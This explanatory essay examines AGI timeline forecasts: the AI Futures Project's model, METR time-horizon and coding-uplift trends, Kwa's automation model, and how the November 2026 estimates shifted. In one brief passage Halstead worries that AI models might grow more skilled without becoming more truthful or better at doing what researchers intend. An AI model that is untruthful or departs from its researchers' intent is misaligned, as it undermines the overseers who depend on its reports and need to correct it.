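The shape of the curve can matter more than either. The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the horizon to come faster than the last. It reasons that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite, and that doubling at a steady rate can never produce an infinite horizon. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one year in May 2028, three years two months later, and becomes infinite by August 2029. The choice between a one-year and a three-year threshold therefore hardly affects the forecast date.

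In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that if the time horizon doubled at a steady rate instead of an accelerating one, his date for automated programming would move back five years, to 2034. If it kept doubling every four months, the date would be 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa warns that the parameter for accelerating doubling could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter precisely, because the time horizon is too loosely defined.

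### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows AI through three stages.

| Stage | What AI takes over | Milestone at or near the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programming for AI research | Automated coder: a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
| 2 | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Superhuman AI researcher: AI can do all AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
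| 3 | Improving itself without human researchers | Top-expert-dominating AI: at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The last milestone is the closest to AGI. The model's main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Companies increase computing power by spending more, and they make software more efficient through research. Research output depends on how much code people and AI can write, how much computing power is available for experiments, and research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better AI writes more code and eventually has better taste, which improves the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for its 33 parameters to produce a range of dates.

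The first version used the time horizon to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives. One is based on company revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version needs only three numbers, which Kokotajlo estimated as an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain, since an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help.

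5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the date would be May 2029. It would be November 2027 if the gain doubled every 3.5 months, which is the rate the project calculates from surveys of Anthropic's staff after correcting for one unusually strong model.

The three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he and his colleagues guessed the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Agreement between separate teams would be better evidence.

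After running the model, each forecaster adjusts the result for what it leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports these adjusted forecasts.

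| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down.

Lifland had good reason to allow for mistakes. With its median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* put a similar programming milestone in January 2027, and the December 2025 version put it in December 2031. About two years of that difference came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the programming. The old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Updated parameter estimates, slower growth in computing and staff, and the limited supply of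 computing for experiments each added about a year. Most of the five-year difference therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

### Why uneven abilities could delay AGI

An automated coder might still be unable to do most other jobs. Suppose AGI needs five abilities, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all five by then depends on how closely their arrivals are linked.

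| How the abilities are related | Chance that all five arrive by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 3% (0.5⁵) |
| Partly linked | 30% |
| All arrive together | 50% |

The middle row assumes that a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. Each ability has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. The general factor in benchmark scores gives some reason to reject full independence, since the same growth in computing and data seems to improve many abilities. But abilities can improve together and still cross their thresholds years apart.

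In the next example, AGI requires three abilities, each measured on an index like the ECI. Programming is 10 points below the required level, legal judgement is 20 points below and learning on the job is 30 points below. AGI arrives when all three have reached that level.

| Rate of progress | Programming | Legal judgement | Learning on the job | Wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 8 points a year | 1.25 years | 2.5 years | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
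| All at 15 points a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Only programming at 15 | 8 months | 2.5 years | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |

In the last row, progress in programming is nearly twice as fast, but this does not bring AGI any closer. An index made up mostly of programming tests would still show a sharp acceleration.

Second Thoughts uses this kind of reasoning to argue that METR's original trend does not yield an AGI date. METR rated the messiness of its more realistic tasks from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks also had clear instructions and didn't require working with other people. METR found fairly similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, which is some evidence that the trend extends to messier work, but it had no very messy tasks to check. The article also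 described models as almost completely unable to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but the best score has since passed 80%. A weakness can therefore disappear quickly, though developers may have trained models specifically to remove that one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to seeking a date for AGI at all. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no level of ability will make AI suddenly transform the economy, because its effects depend on what products people build and how quickly organisations adopt them. On this view, even if we knew exactly when AI would pass some set of tests, we would know little about when most people's lives would change.

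That is a strong argument against treating AGI as a single event. It applies less well to the superhuman AI researcher, which would matter mainly through its effect on AI research. One company could use such a researcher without waiting for the rest of the economy. But this change might also be gradual. AI might take over writing code first, then running experiments, while people keep choosing the research direction for years.

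### Whether research ability is enough

Kokotajlo responds to the argument from unevenness by arguing that AI doesn't need every ability first, because if it becomes good enough at AI research, it can help develop the abilities it lacks. In the earlier example, programming reaches the required level after eight months. If AI then speeds up progress in everything else from 8 points a year to 15, learning on the job reaches its required level after 2.3 years instead of 3.75. If AI raises the rate only to 10, it takes 3.1 years.

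He considers two weaknesses of current AI especially plausible as lasting obstacles. It doesn't keep learning from experience, and it needs far more data than people do. But he thinks much larger versions of today's systems could still automate nearly all AI research. They could pool the experience of thousands of deployed copies, keep extensive notes and train often on new practice tasks. Researchers, by then mostly AI, would soon find methods that remove the weaknesses.

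For this to work, AI has to get more out of a limited number of experiments. Faster programming helps less and less when experiments have to wait for computers, but better research taste would make each experiment more informative. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project calculated what would happen after full automation if only taste kept improving. In the median case, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of runs, the doublings got faster.

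Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, three take about 22 months and progress keeps slowing. If each takes 30% less time than the last, three take about 13 months and all later doublings together would take only about seven more, though a physical limit would eventually stop them. Growth in computing power speeds up progress in both cases, so the project's forecasts don't depend entirely on taste.

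A company also has to train AI to have better judgement, which is difficult when the right answer takes months to emerge. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. As described earlier, METR's staff found that the tests models designed were useless. Halstead also suggests that progress could stall if models became more skilled without becoming more truthful and better at doing what researchers intend.

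Work outside AI research that is hard to check poses a further problem. An AI researcher might invent a much better way to learn hospital management, but someone would still have to test whether the resulting system manages wards well. That takes real patients and months of waiting, unless the system can learn enough from existing records. The step from research ability to general ability matters most for AGI but has the least evidence behind it, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own translation between the two is "very rough".

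Kwa's model shows how far research automation might go on more cautious assumptions. It has only 8 parameters and never lets AI automate all AI research. The time horizon plays no part in it, and neither does research taste as a separate skill. The share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))

- f is the share of tasks automated.
- E is effective compute.
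- E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks.
- v sets how quickly more effective compute leads to more automation.

If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, the earlier formula for a research project gives a speed-up of human labour of 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of work automated. This is 2 times at 50% automation, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The model then accounts for diminishing returns and the need for computing power.

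The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That seems too confident, because the inputs are educated guesses. His range for v implies that going from 50% to 99% automation requires between a thousandfold and a 240-millionfold increase in effective compute. He also says the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did little research before 2025.

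Data from AI companies suggest that benchmarks make automation look closer than it is. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at real tasks their staff give it. From these data, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

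A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace, so it would delay the forecast without changing its direction. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Part of the gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's testers may take up to ten times as long on a task as someone who already knows the code, so the same task counts as longer on METR's scale. This difference doesn't explain why OpenAI's horizon grew more slowly, but a few months of data from one company can't show whether the slower growth will last.

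### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as showing that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's main estimate of 1.9 gives about the same figure if AI accounts for 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

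The forecasters now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by around the end of 2028, and Lifland gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
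| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

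These results are less independent than five separate forecasts would be, since most rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. The last one also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the earlier model's runs reached 1.7 by November 2026.

Suppose a forecaster started with that 4% probability and then read METR's report. If an assessment of this kind would report such a high figure 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the probability that it is true would rise to 25% (0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096)). Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that the model gave 1.7 too low a probability. That is reasonable if other evidence supports it, but then the model's other predictions also deserve less trust. When Lifland and colleagues kept only runs that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date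 moved later, because AI's effect typically grew more slowly in those runs.

Others had also expected less. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a survey described by METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's findings make such a tripling more plausible but don't settle whether it will happen, because they concern one company and a different measure.

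Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much" because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The group's assessment has also changed quickly, which is another reason for caution. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by their own estimate, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction were closer to the predictions. Nine months later, AI's effect on research was the main reason for saying that reality was ahead of the scenario. That effect surely grew in the meantime, but such a large reversal also suggests that nobody has been able to measure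 it well.

### Why the same trend gives different dates

Acceleration can make a forecast either more or less certain. Suppose AI is somewhere between 20 and 60 index points short of AGI.

| What the forecaster knows about the rate | Earliest | Latest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will stay at 8 points a year | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 5 years |
| It will stay at 15 points a year | 1.3 years | 4 years | 2.7 years |
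| It could be anywhere from 8 to 15 | 1.3 years | 7.5 years | 6.2 years |

A lasting rise in the rate of progress narrows the range of likely AGI dates because AI covers any remaining distance sooner, but the range widens if the rise might be temporary. Evidence of slower progress can also widen it, according to an answer to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. If AGI doesn't arrive while companies are rapidly adding computing power and staff, it has to arrive later, when both grow more slowly and each remaining step could take many years. That helps explain why Lifland's 90% date in August was 2070, when his median was 2030.

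Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, accepts that METR's report points to faster progress but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He explains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can lead to very different dates. Inside the AI Futures Project, too, Kokotajlo and Lifland's spring 2026 estimates of the horizon's doubling time were only two weeks apart, but their medians for an automated coder were two years apart. Over nine or ten doublings, the two weeks add up to about five months, so the rest of the gap must come from other judgements, such as the required horizon, the shape of the curve and the allowance for mistakes.

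Forecasters who agree about when AI will automate programming can also disagree about how soon broader abilities will follow. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an automated coder slightly sooner than Lifland did, but AI that matches top experts in nearly everything slightly later. Someone who believes that research ability will quickly lead to the other abilities might put the two milestones a year apart, while someone who thinks each profession needs its own data and feedback might put them decades apart. Kokotajlo would like a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months, so that forecasters could extend a measured trend. Such studies would help settle when AI can take over programming, but would do little to settle how long the other abilities will take after that.
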